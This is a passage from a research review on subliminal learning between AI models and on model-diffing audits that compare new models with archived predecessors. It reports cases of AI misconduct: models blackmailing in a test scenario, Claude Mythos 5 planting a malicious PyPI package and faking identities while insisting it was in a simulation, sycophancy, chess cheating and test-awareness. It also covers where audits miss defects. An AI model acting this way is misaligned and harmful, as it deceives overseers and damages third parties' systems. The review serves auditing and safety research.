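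Within those limits, the internal trace faded slowly, with the probe score falling by about 7% each time the number of generations doubled. If that continued, generation 100 would still score 45% as high as its teacher, though ten generations are too few to tell whether the score would eventually level off. The researchers could build the probe only because they knew which trait to look for and had kept both the teachers and the untouched base model.

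### Low-rank training and fading traits

In all of their experiments, Vo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively few computing resources. LoRA leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whereas full fine-tuning can change every weight. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be.

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning was a side effect of LoRA. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found transfer only with low-rank training. If Nief and colleagues were right, the effect would matter little to developers that fine-tune whole models.

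Nief and colleagues also found that a student's preferences depended heavily on context. They trained one student on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When asked about animals with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers, compared with about 1% with Qwen's default prompt.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) overturned the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues chose the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for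 a fully fine-tuned one. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

More data passed on more of the preference only if the examples were new. Students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences soon memorised them, and at higher ranks they still showed less of the preference than students trained twice on 25,800 sequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can memorise a small dataset, but that learning the teacher's underlying tendency is simpler when the dataset is large. A developer could therefore test a sample of synthetic data, find no effect, and still pass on the trait by training on the full set.

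Whether traits fade or grow over many generations seems to depend on whether each generation starts from the original model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, hopelessness and superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous model's outputs. Unlike the owl-lovers' numbers, these outputs could show the trait openly. When each round started with the original model and trained it to imitate the previous model's text, the traits usually faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 trials, only 12 showed clear growth. Even this growth was sensitive to small changes in the training data. In one case, superstition increased over the generations when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but disappeared almost completely when it had learned from 26.

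The result was different when Roe and colleagues used preference training and kept updating the same weights. In each round, they marked the latest model's answers as better and the original model's answers as worse. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. A company that keeps updating one model with new preference data therefore has more reason to worry about growing defects than one that starts each release from a clean base model.

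Inherited defects are different from model collapse, in which repeated training on generated data damages a model's output as a whole. Developers can avoid collapse by mixing in real data. A model with an inherited defect may otherwise work well. In one of the owl lineages, Vo and colleagues measured how probable the answers were under the base model, a rough test for incoherent text, and the later generations' answers were more probable than the first generation's. The two problems can occur together. The answers became less varied in two of the three owl lineages, and when Roe and colleagues saw superstition grow, the model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

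### Models with different bases

Developers often train on the outputs of other companies' models, and they may build their own new releases on new base models. If subliminal learning worked only between copies of the same model, it would matter much less in these cases. In the original study, a preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base. They used small models, mostly with 160 million or 1 billion parameters, whose makers had varied the starting weights and training data in known ways. They counted a transfer as clear if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When students trained on number sequences from a teacher of the same model, 97% of runs in one family passed this test, and the typical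 gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% passed, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfers between different models came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability. Feng and colleagues also found only weak transfer between different bases.

A newer training method may remove some of this protection. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues report that developers increasingly use this method in post-training. When they tried it on 30 pairs of different models, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26. This happened partly because the teacher gave the word "bear" a higher probability even where the text had nothing to do with animals. When the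 researchers hid the probabilities of animal names, transfer between two models of different sizes almost disappeared. Developers could take the same precaution against a known trait, but they would need to know which words to hide.

Tang and colleagues also found that a model can be good at passing on a preference but bad at acquiring one, or the reverse. These abilities appeared at different points in pre-training. A trait that fails to pass between two checkpoints may still pass when one of them is paired with another model.

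Ordinary answers can carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers can. Google's Gemma 3 tends to express despair when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) trained a Qwen base model on Gemma 3's answers to 20,000 varied prompts, after using another AI model to check the answers and removing about 1,000 that showed any negative emotion. The Qwen model still became gloomier than one trained on Llama's answers. Removing almost twice as many answers barely reduced the effect.

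In a second test, Conmy used a fictional scenario from Anthropic in which a model can blackmail an employee. Gemma 4 did so almost every time. After training on Gemma 4's answers to the same 20,000 prompts, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super resorted to blackmail in 26% of runs, up from 5%. Removing the 4% of prompts that involved role-play made no difference. When Conmy kept those prompts but replaced Gemma's answers with ones from a model that rarely blackmailed, the rate fell to 9%. However, a Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers hardly ever resorted to blackmail.

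It isn't clear whether this transfer is subliminal learning, because ordinary text can contain hints that a filter misses. A teacher model that favors Britain may never mention the country but write slightly more about rain or fish and chips. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI models can often spot such hints by reading the data. Either way, a developer can remove every explicit sign of a trait from the data and still pass the trait on.

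### Uncertainty about the largest models

It is hard to tell how much this matters for frontier models, the most capable ones. In most of the experiments, a student learned from a single teacher, and the researchers tested it straight away. Frontier developers mix data from many sources and then train the model further. Mixing might dilute a trait until it disappears, or several teachers with the same fault might reinforce it. Vo and colleagues leave this question open. Further training could remove the trait, or only teach the model not to show it in the situations testers usually create.

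It also matters whether successive models share a base, which outsiders often don't know. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 share one, for example, a hidden trait could pass between them fairly easily. If each has a new base, the evidence from number sequences is more reassuring, but a trait could still pass through ordinary answers or a faulty reward, as the goblins did.

Researchers also know little about how well the most worrying traits pass from one model to the next. Dubiński and colleagues were concerned about models that secretly favour a person or government, or that behave well except when they can cheat without consequences. They studied answers in French and chess instead, because the worrying tendencies are difficult to produce and measure reliably. A developer might have the same difficulty with a real defect, and would not know in advance which one to look for.

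Researchers also don't know whether a model that never shows a trait can still pass it on. To test this, Vo and colleagues suggest continuing a lineage after the owls have disappeared from its answers. The trait may still be detectable in the weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between models through number sequences and then used the students to guide an image generator. Some preferences never appeared in the images, but the researchers could still identify nearly all of them from the students' weights.

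## How an old model is compared with a new one

The differences an auditor can find between two models depend on the auditor's access to them. A customer can only send prompts to each model and read the answers. Some services also supply the probabilities of possible next tokens, and a developer with both sets of weights can examine the models' activations. At every level of access, comparison reveals only differences, so it misses any defect that both models share.

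### Identical prompts and scored answers

The simplest comparison audit requires only the ability to prompt both models, a rule for scoring the answers, and a scorer who doesn't know which model wrote each answer. The result is a rate for each model, such as how often it gives harmful advice or mentions owls.

Since both models answer the same prompts, the auditor can compare them prompt by prompt, and an unusually hard prompt affects both. For yes-or-no results, the software library described in *evalci* (2026) offers McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models differ. The approve-or-decline cases that Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed show how it works. Llama 3.3 70B and its recommended replacement, GPT-OSS 120B, disagreed on 19 of the 50, or 38%, and in 18 of the 19 Llama approved and GPT-OSS declined. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, the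 probability of a split at least this uneven would have been

2 × (1 + 19) / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.00008

The 19 disagreements could fall into 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible patterns. The replacement declines in every disagreement in one pattern, and in all but one disagreement in 19 others. Counting the equivalent patterns in the opposite direction doubles the total to 40, or about 1 in 13,000. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the replacement's tendency to decline.

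False alarms become a problem when an auditor tests many traits. With the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests on two equivalent models would produce about five. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The results supported ranking one model above another only when the calculation accounted for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Questions on the same subject provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, because a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong.

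This method costs little when both models are in service, even with a thousand prompts. If one has been retired, most of the cost is in running it again. But the method measures only what the auditor thought to measure, so a test of loan decisions would not have found the goblins.

### Searching the answers for surprises

Programmers use "diff" tools to see which lines of a program have changed since the last version. Model diffing applies the same idea to neural networks. The auditor searches for differences between two models without specifying in advance what they might be. Some methods need only the models' answers.

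Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested one such method in February 2026. It has four steps:

1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Ask another language model to list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". Drop any group in which less than 65% of the differences point to the same model.
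4. Ask a language model to judge each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, without telling it which model wrote which answer.

The output is a list of hypotheses, each with two scores. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the hypothesised behaviour appears, and accuracy is how often the judge then attributes it to the expected model.

The researchers compared this method with a more elaborate one, in which a third model reads all the answers and a program called a sparse autoencoder splits its activations into features, which are patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The method then looks for features that appear more often in one model's answers than in the other's. The two methods' findings were similar in accuracy and frequency, but the simpler method gave broader descriptions. For example, it reported that a model used more tables, while the sparse autoencoder method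 reported more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up tables.

Both methods found real changes. The researchers compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with a preview of the next one and found several undocumented differences. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. They also tested a Qwen model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave unethical or dangerous advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only about 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), so a much smaller set could easily have missed this behavior.

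Both methods missed that a version of Google's Gemma had learned to assume its users were women, though they correctly detected that its answers were shorter and worse. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even on those it rarely appeared. Kempf and colleagues conclude that these methods are too little tested to rely on alone for a safety audit.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, control false alarms more strictly. They sort the prompts by topic, and for each topic a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second language model then tries to use that difference to tell apart the two models being compared, on prompts that weren't used to propose it. A statistical correction keeps the expected share of false findings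 among the accepted differences to about 5%.

To test the method, the researchers gave one copy of a model a system prompt with a hidden personality and compared it with an ordinary copy. They did this four times for each of 36 personalities, and in every run at least one accepted hypothesis described the right personality. But a personality that affects most answers is easier to find than a rare fault. Each hypothesis cost about $0.09, so the 200 they generated for each later comparison would cost around $18.

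Those later comparisons found unintended side effects. After researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, its responses often drifted to Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned these places. A standard test that measured only the model's yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. The findings also depended on the prompts. For a model that had been made to forget Harry Potter, 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality produced no accepted findings, while 50 from prompts about people and other named subjects produced about ten.

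Researchers at Google DeepMind compare two models using an agent that writes its own prompts instead of relying on a fixed set. The agent starts with one prompt and the instruction to assume that the models are identical. It has at most ten turns and can request up to five answers to a prompt from each model at a time. When it notices a pattern, it tests the pattern on new prompts and looks for exceptions. It then reports either one difference, with evidence, or that it found none. The researchers ran it 50 times for each pair of models, with different starting prompts.

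The agent compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that, in stories about brave professionals, the newer model made the heroes male and often named them Elias Thorne, while the older one varied their names and sex. The agent rarely reported a difference when the researchers gave it two identical models.

The researchers also planted behaviours for the agent to find. In one test, a model answered in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words, and the agent correctly reported that the model switched to French for short prompts. The agent was generally better at finding a behaviour than at identifying its trigger. With subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual, an agent that could see both models almost always did better than one that could see only the altered model. But the agent that could see both also missed the Gemma model's assumption about women.

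Next-token probabilities can provide more information than the answers alone. The method in *Diff Mining* (2026) runs two models on the same text, compares the scores they give to each possible next token, and picks out the tokens that best characterise the change. When a model had been fine-tuned on two topics, the method could separate the topics. It might reveal a preference that a model rarely expresses, if the preference makes a telltale word more probable in unrelated text, as it did in the bear experiment by Tang and colleagues.

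### Comparing the models' internals

Someone with both sets of weights can also compare what happens inside the models. Different models represent the same concept with different numbers, so a crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for both. Each feature has one direction in the old model's activations and another in the new model's.

Suppose a piece of text produces activations *a* in the old model and *b* in the new one. The crosscoder converts them into a list *z* of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and uses that list to reconstruct both:

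*a* ≈ *Az*  and  *b* ≈ *Bz*

Column *i* of the table *A* is the direction of feature *i* in the old model, and column *i* of *B* is its direction in the new one. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the reconstructions as accurate as possible. The auditor then compares the lengths of each feature's two directions:

*R* = |*Bᵢ*| / (|*Aᵢ*| + |*Bᵢ*|)

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the old model, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the new one. A value near 0.5 means both models use it.

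Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding features that only one model has, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations and so reduces the total error more. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) addressed this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Of the dictionary's 131,072 features, 6,554 could be used only for the first model, 6,554 only for the second, and the other 117,964 for both.

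The researchers applied crosscoders to models with different designs, which had never been done before. They collected 100 million matched pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats. The models' tokenizers didn't always split text in the same places. One might treat "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", so the researchers matched stretches of text and used the activations at the end of each stretch. Claude Opus 4.1 described each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly and flagged features that might be harmful. The researchers then strengthened or weakened selected features while the model was running to see whether its behaviour changed.

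Researchers comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers weakened the feature, Qwen gave a more truthful answer, and when they strengthened it, Qwen produced propaganda. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, the researchers found a feature they hadn't known about in GPT-OSS 20B that made the model refuse requests for copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

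Most of the features the method assigned to only one model were false alarms that did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, reserving space for each model helped the crosscoder find more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but usually increased the number of false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile because an auditor can check and discard a false alarm but can't check a fault the method missed. The results also varied across five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, in only two or three.

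Collecting the activations took three Nvidia H100 chips about a day, and training each crosscoder took one chip a day. At Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour per chip, collecting the activations and training one crosscoder would cost about $190 for 96 chip-hours. The descriptions needed about 500,000 queries to Claude, which would cost $5,000 even at one cent each. These models were small, and comparing two frontier models would cost far more.

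Small changes from fine-tuning are harder to find because they contribute little to the total reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained a crosscoder to predict the difference *b* − *a* as well as the activations themselves. They tested it on ten models with known fine-tuned behaviours and found relevant features in all ten, while earlier crosscoders succeeded on four to six. When they compared two identical models, every *R* value for the features that could differ was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference.

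One of the ten models had been trained on number sequences and had learned from them to prefer cats. The crosscoder found a feature that responded to cats and to similar number sequences. When the researchers suppressed it, the model no longer named cats when asked for its favourite animal. But adding the feature to the original model made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, and had little consistent effect on unrelated questions. The method therefore detected this case of subliminal learning, though less clearly than it detects other fine-tuned behaviours.

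An exclusive feature also doesn't prove that a model has gained a new concept, because fine-tuning can change how a model represents an existing one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that current dictionary methods can't tell these cases apart. Even a new feature may not affect what the model writes, and establishing that it does requires an experiment in which researchers change the feature and observe the result.

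Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how the model came to recognise when it was being tested. However, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026) noted that researchers had not yet applied the new kind of crosscoder to frontier models.

### The defect both models share

Anthropic compares model diffing to editing a new edition of an encyclopedia. The editor trusts the old edition and reads only the entries that have changed. This saves a lot of work, but the editor will miss any errors carried over from the old edition.

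For any trait that an auditor can score, the comparison produces a difference:

*d* = rate(new) − rate(reference)

If both models give dangerous advice on 20% of prompts, *d* is zero. More prompts would only give a more precise zero.

The ten-generation owl experiment shows how this happens in a lineage. Vo and colleagues found that generation ten mentioned owls in 38 of 180 answers, or 21.1%. They plotted generation nine's rate but didn't state it. Between generations five and ten, each generation kept about 93% of the previous one's rate on average, so a reasonable estimate for generation nine is 21.1 / 0.93 = 22.7%. Compared with its parent, generation ten has

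*d* = 21.1 − 22.7 = −1.6 percentage points

and looks like a slight improvement. With the untouched base, which never mentioned owls, as the reference, *d* is +21.1 points.

The size of the gap determines how many answers the auditor needs. Let *p* and *q* be the two models' rates. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent answers from each model is approximately

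*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / *d*²

For generations ten and nine, this gives 7.85 × (0.167 + 0.175) / 0.0159², or about 10,600. The formula is unreliable when one rate is zero, so the base model's figure in this table comes from an exact test.

| Reference for generation ten | Owl answers in reference | *d* | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation nine | about 22.7% | −1.6 points | about 10,600 |
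| Generation one | 55.6% | −34.4 points | 28 |
| Untouched base | 0% | +21.1 points | 36 |

The auditor needs about 300 times as many answers to compare the model with its parent as to compare it with the base. With 500 answers from each model, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more around these rates. The answers also have to be independent. In each of the three lineages, generation ten mentioned owls on only six to nine of the 20 test prompts, so asking the same 20 questions 530 times each would be much less informative than asking 10,600 different questions.

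Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) bases the sample size on how much the difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. If the two models tend to mention owls on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.5, the number needed falls by half, to about 5,300.

An auditor could feasibly collect that many short answers, but the result would be of little use because it would show only that the new model mentioned owls slightly less often than its parent. An auditor who already suspected that the new model mentioned owls too often could measure its rate without any reference and see that it was high. Comparison is most valuable when nobody knows what to look for, which is also when a shared defect is easiest to miss.

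The automated methods can also miss faults that both models share. A language model used to list differences between answers is unlikely to list a fault that appears in both. A crosscoder would probably put the fault among its 117,964 shared features, while the auditor examined the 13,108 exclusive ones. The tests on identical models were meant to show that these methods don't raise false alarms, but they would also find no differences if both models had the same serious defect.

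In one Google DeepMind experiment, researchers altered a model so that it changed its indentation of Python code when a prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that saw both versions noticed the indentation, while an agent that saw only the altered version missed it but noticed that the model named nearly all the dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby. This habit presumably came from the original model, so comparing the two would have given the agent little reason to report it. Auditors therefore still need to examine the new model on its own, even when a good reference model is available.

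### Choosing a reference model

The obvious model to compare a new one with is its immediate parent. The two usually have similar abilities and style, so there are fewer irrelevant differences to examine, and a fault that appears only in the new model should stand out. But the parent is the worst choice for finding inherited defects, and comparing against it can also miss a fault that grows slowly. If a harmful behaviour rises from 10% to 12% between two releases, the auditor needs about 3,800 answers from each model to detect the change. If it rises by two points in each of ten releases, from 10% to 30%, about 59 answers each from the first and last models are enough to detect the total change, provided someone has kept the first model.

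Comparing a new model with an early ancestor can reveal both slow growth and defects that entered the lineage after that ancestor. OpenAI's first check for goblins, for example, measured how much more often ChatGPT had mentioned them since GPT-5.1 came out. Comparing GPT-5.5 only with GPT-5.4 would have shown the latest increase but understated the total growth. But the auditor has to go back far enough. Generation one of the owl lineage already had the preference, more strongly than generation ten, so comparing the two gives a large negative *d*, which an auditor who investigated only increases would ignore. Since nobody knows in advance when a fault began, it helps to test several ancestors.

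The further back the auditor goes, the more the models differ in ability. Suppose a new model cheats at chess by editing the file that stores the position, and a predecessor from three years earlier never does. The predecessor may be more honest, or it may be unable to edit the file. The auditor should check that the old model can perform the action when told to, and compare the models only on tasks that both can do.

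Differences in answer length cause a similar problem. In one of Kempf and colleagues' tests, the original model's answers averaged 496 tokens and the fine-tuned model's averaged 68. A model that writes seven times as much can mention goblins more often in total, even if its rate per word is no higher. The auditor can count mentions per thousand words or limit both models' answers to the same length.

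The base model is the best reference for studying inheritance. It shares the new model's design and most of its history, so comparing the two isolates the effect of training on the older model's outputs. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning texts from DeepSeek's R1. Of 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality, 108 passed their test. The trained version reasoned step by step, as intended, but it also more consistently rejected harm and supported human supervision. Pope and colleagues suggest that it may have inherited these desirable tendencies from DeepSeek's model along with the reasoning.

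This comparison still can't show that the teacher caused the effect, because training on any teacher's answers might have done the same. A better test trains two copies of the base model, one on the suspect model's answers and one on another model's answers to the same prompts. Conmy did this with Gemma and Llama, and counted only the difference between the two students as evidence about Gemma. The method requires a copy of the base model, which Anthropic's pledge doesn't clearly cover. It also can't detect a defect that the base model already had, for example from web pages written by earlier models.

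Comparing a model with one from an independent lineage, such as another company's model, can reveal defects that a whole family of models shares. If every Llama model tended towards American exceptionalism, comparing a new Llama with an earlier one might not show it, while comparing it with Qwen might. But Llama and Qwen also differ in training data, design and purpose, so the comparison would show many differences and give little indication of what caused each one.

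The independence of two models is also hard to verify. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature again in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is built on Qwen3-8B. If they had compared those two models, the crosscoder might have classified the feature as shared. Companies also train on one another's outputs, so models with different names and designs may have learned from the same model's outputs.

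Differences in design affect internal comparisons most. A feature that appears in only one model may be a concept that the other represents in a different way. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no matching direction in Llama for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, but they stress that this doesn't mean Llama lacks the concept. Models with the same design can also be hard to compare, and their method performed poorly in early tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

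Even with the right reference, the prompts can hide a difference between the models. An empty system prompt stopped generation ten of the owl lineage from mentioning owls, and a prompt that told the model it was ChatGPT had nearly the same effect. With the ChatGPT prompt, Vo and colleagues found owls in 3 of generation ten's 180 answers and 1 of the base's 300, a gap too small to rule out chance. Using the same system prompt for both models makes the comparison fair, but that prompt may suppress the trait. An auditor should therefore also run each model with the system prompt it was deployed with, and with any prompt used in its training.

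Comparing the new model with several reference models gives the auditor more evidence about where a fault came from. If the new model and its parent have a fault that the base model and an unrelated model don't, it is more likely that the new model inherited it, though the same training method could have produced it in both. If all four have the fault, the cause may be something common to most training data. The developer has to fix a harmful fault in either case.

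### When a difference is not a defect

A comparison can show that two models differ without showing which is better. In the 38% of cases where Groq's recommended replacement reversed Llama's decision, the new model almost always declined something the old one had approved. The new model might have been too strict, or Llama too lenient. Ku and Siddiqui measured whether decisions changed and had no set of correct decisions to check either model against.

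The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used only 50 cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 52%. Some reversals may have come from the models' different settings. GPT-OSS could write up to 900 tokens and was set to low reasoning, while Llama was limited to 120 tokens and had no reasoning setting. Random variation explains little of the difference between the models, since repeating a question to the same model rarely changed its decision.

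Two models can disagree often even when neither replaced the other. GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, the smaller and larger versions of one design, came out on the same day and reached different decisions on 15 of the 50 cases (30%). A reversal rate of 38% is therefore not extraordinary for two models of different sizes and origins, and it isn't evidence of an inherited or newly introduced fault.

Sometimes the older model looks more suspect than the new one. Llama 3.1 8B approved 49 of the 50 cases. Groq recommended replacing it with GPT-OSS 20B, which approved 17, so 64% of the decisions changed. A model that approves nearly everything may hardly be distinguishing between the cases, so replacing it could be an improvement. An auditor who treated the old model as the standard would instead report a serious problem with the new one.

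Other differences are deliberate. GPT-OSS 20B's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text surprised the researchers who found it, but the model's developer may well have wanted it. To call a difference a defect, the auditor needs a standard independent of both models, such as correct answers from human experts or the developer's published rules for the model's behavior. With expert decisions on the 50 cases, Ku and Siddiqui could have counted how many of the 19 reversals were improvements. They could also have checked whether Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B were both wrong on any of the 31 cases where they agreed.

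## What an archive protects against if no comparison is required

Anthropic has promised to keep its old models but not to compare them with new ones. How much this promise protects against inherited defects depends on the steps required between storing a model and correcting its successor.

### From a stored file to a corrected model

For a stored model to stop an inherited defect, six things have to go right:

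1. The developer kept the right model, which may be a base model that customers never used.
2. Someone can still load and run it.
3. Someone compares it with the new model.
4. The stored model doesn't have the defect.
5. The comparison reveals the defect.
6. The developer acts before the defect does harm or enters the next model's training data.

Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance of stopping the defect is the product of six conditional probabilities:

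*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

Nobody has measured these probabilities. The figures in this table are guesses that only illustrate how they combine.

| Step | Chance if the earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Right model kept | 95% | 95% |
| Model runs | 90% | 85.5% |
| Someone compares | 50% | 42.8% |
| Stored model lacks the defect | 50% | 21.4% |
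| Comparison reveals it | 60% | 12.8% |
| Developer acts in time | 70% | 9.0% |

With these figures, the archive stops 9.0% of inherited defects, or about one in eleven. Perfect storage, with the first two steps at 100%, would raise this only to 10.5%. Making comparison certain would instead double it to 18.0%. If the developer also tested several older models, so that at least one lacked the defect 80% of the time, it would reach 28.7%. If nobody makes a comparison, *p*₃ is zero and so is *P*, however good the archive is.

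That zero applies only to what the archive contributes. A developer can still find a defect by testing the new model on its own, or by listening to complaints, as OpenAI did with the goblins. An unused archive might also make staff more careful if they expect someone to check their work one day, but this too depends on a comparison being a real possibility.

The steps also affect one another. If nobody plans to run an old model, nobody will notice that its tokenizer is missing, so the first two probabilities fall as well. A late comparison is also less useful than an early one. With a 50% chance of a comparison at each of three releases, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one takes place, but by the third release the defect may already have spread through two models and their training data.

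### A fault that the tests missed

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

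Nobody has shown that Mythos 5 inherited this trait, but a search for an inherited trait would have required the same six steps. Mythos 5's recent predecessors were still in service, so storage wasn't the problem. The process failed at the third step. Anthropic tested the model before release, but it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely, and nothing in its audits suggested misalignment this severe.

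The fourth step might have failed too. After the incidents, Anthropic built 12 scenarios that tempt a model into biased reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. It would have looked slightly better than Opus 4.8, which came out just before it, and worse than only one older model, Mythos Preview, which averaged about 2.4.

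Another test showed a much clearer warning sign. Anthropic simulated a security exercise that had no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 39%. By the sample-size formula used for the owls, about 17 runs of each model would have been enough to detect a gap that large. Anthropic could easily have run that many before release, but it had never tested an exercise like this one.

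### What preservation makes possible later

Deletion is permanent, while a developer that keeps a model's weights can decide later what to do with them. In its pledge, Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping the weights, saying it doesn't want to be "irreversibly closing any doors".

Keeping the final weights is easy to justify. At Amazon's cheapest rate, storing three copies of a trillion-parameter model for 30 years would cost about $2,130. If being able to run the model in a future investigation would be worth $1 million to the developer, storage is worth the cost when the chance of such an investigation is above about 0.2%. Keeping a hundred full training states would cost about $1.5 million over the same period. Even with a 50% chance of an investigation, having those states available for it would need to be worth $3 million to the developer, so a developer has more reason to be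 selective about which ones it keeps.

Anthropic has already benefited from keeping a checkpoint that its pledge doesn't clearly cover. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered one of the four incidents, which had happened in January and involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic still had the checkpoint, it could question it about the machines it had attacked instead of relying only on the transcript. In 79% of its answers, the model described the machines as built for the exercise, and in the other 21% as real systems that the organisers had arranged to include. It never described them as unrelated to the exercise.

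Preservation also lets researchers apply new tests to old models. Anthropic ran its biased-reasoning scenarios on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It had retired both models on 15 June 2026, nearly three months before it published the results, so it probably used stored copies. The two models scored about as badly as their immediate successors, so the tendency went back at least to the start of the Claude 4 series and wasn't new in Mythos 5.

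An archive also lets researchers use new methods for examining a model's internals on old models. They could apply the crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken published in 2026 to a model from 2023, if someone had kept its weights and code. An auditor in 2035 will presumably have better tools and may easily find a fault that today's methods miss.

Even a very complete archive may not reveal a fault's cause. Anthropic had its models and training data back to Claude 4, the models' private reasoning, and checkpoints from different stages of training, but still found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the reinforcement learning episodes it examined, but did not become more common as training continued. Anthropic did find that adding more exercises in good behaviour to the training reduced the biased reasoning.

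### Returning to an earlier model

If a new model turns out to be faulty, the developer may be able to restore the old one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. In Anthropic's view, a model-diffing tool might have flagged the change before the update was released.

A company may also have to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Opus 4.8 was still in service, so customers could use a recent model in the meantime.

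Neither return depended on a long-term archive, because the older model was only days or weeks out of date. Going back two years would be much harder. The developer would have to retrieve the weights, find enough chips to serve the public, and persuade customers to accept a less capable model. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any of the company's earlier models, and says people use it with more autonomy. Someone who relied on it for long tasks might find that an older Claude couldn't finish them.

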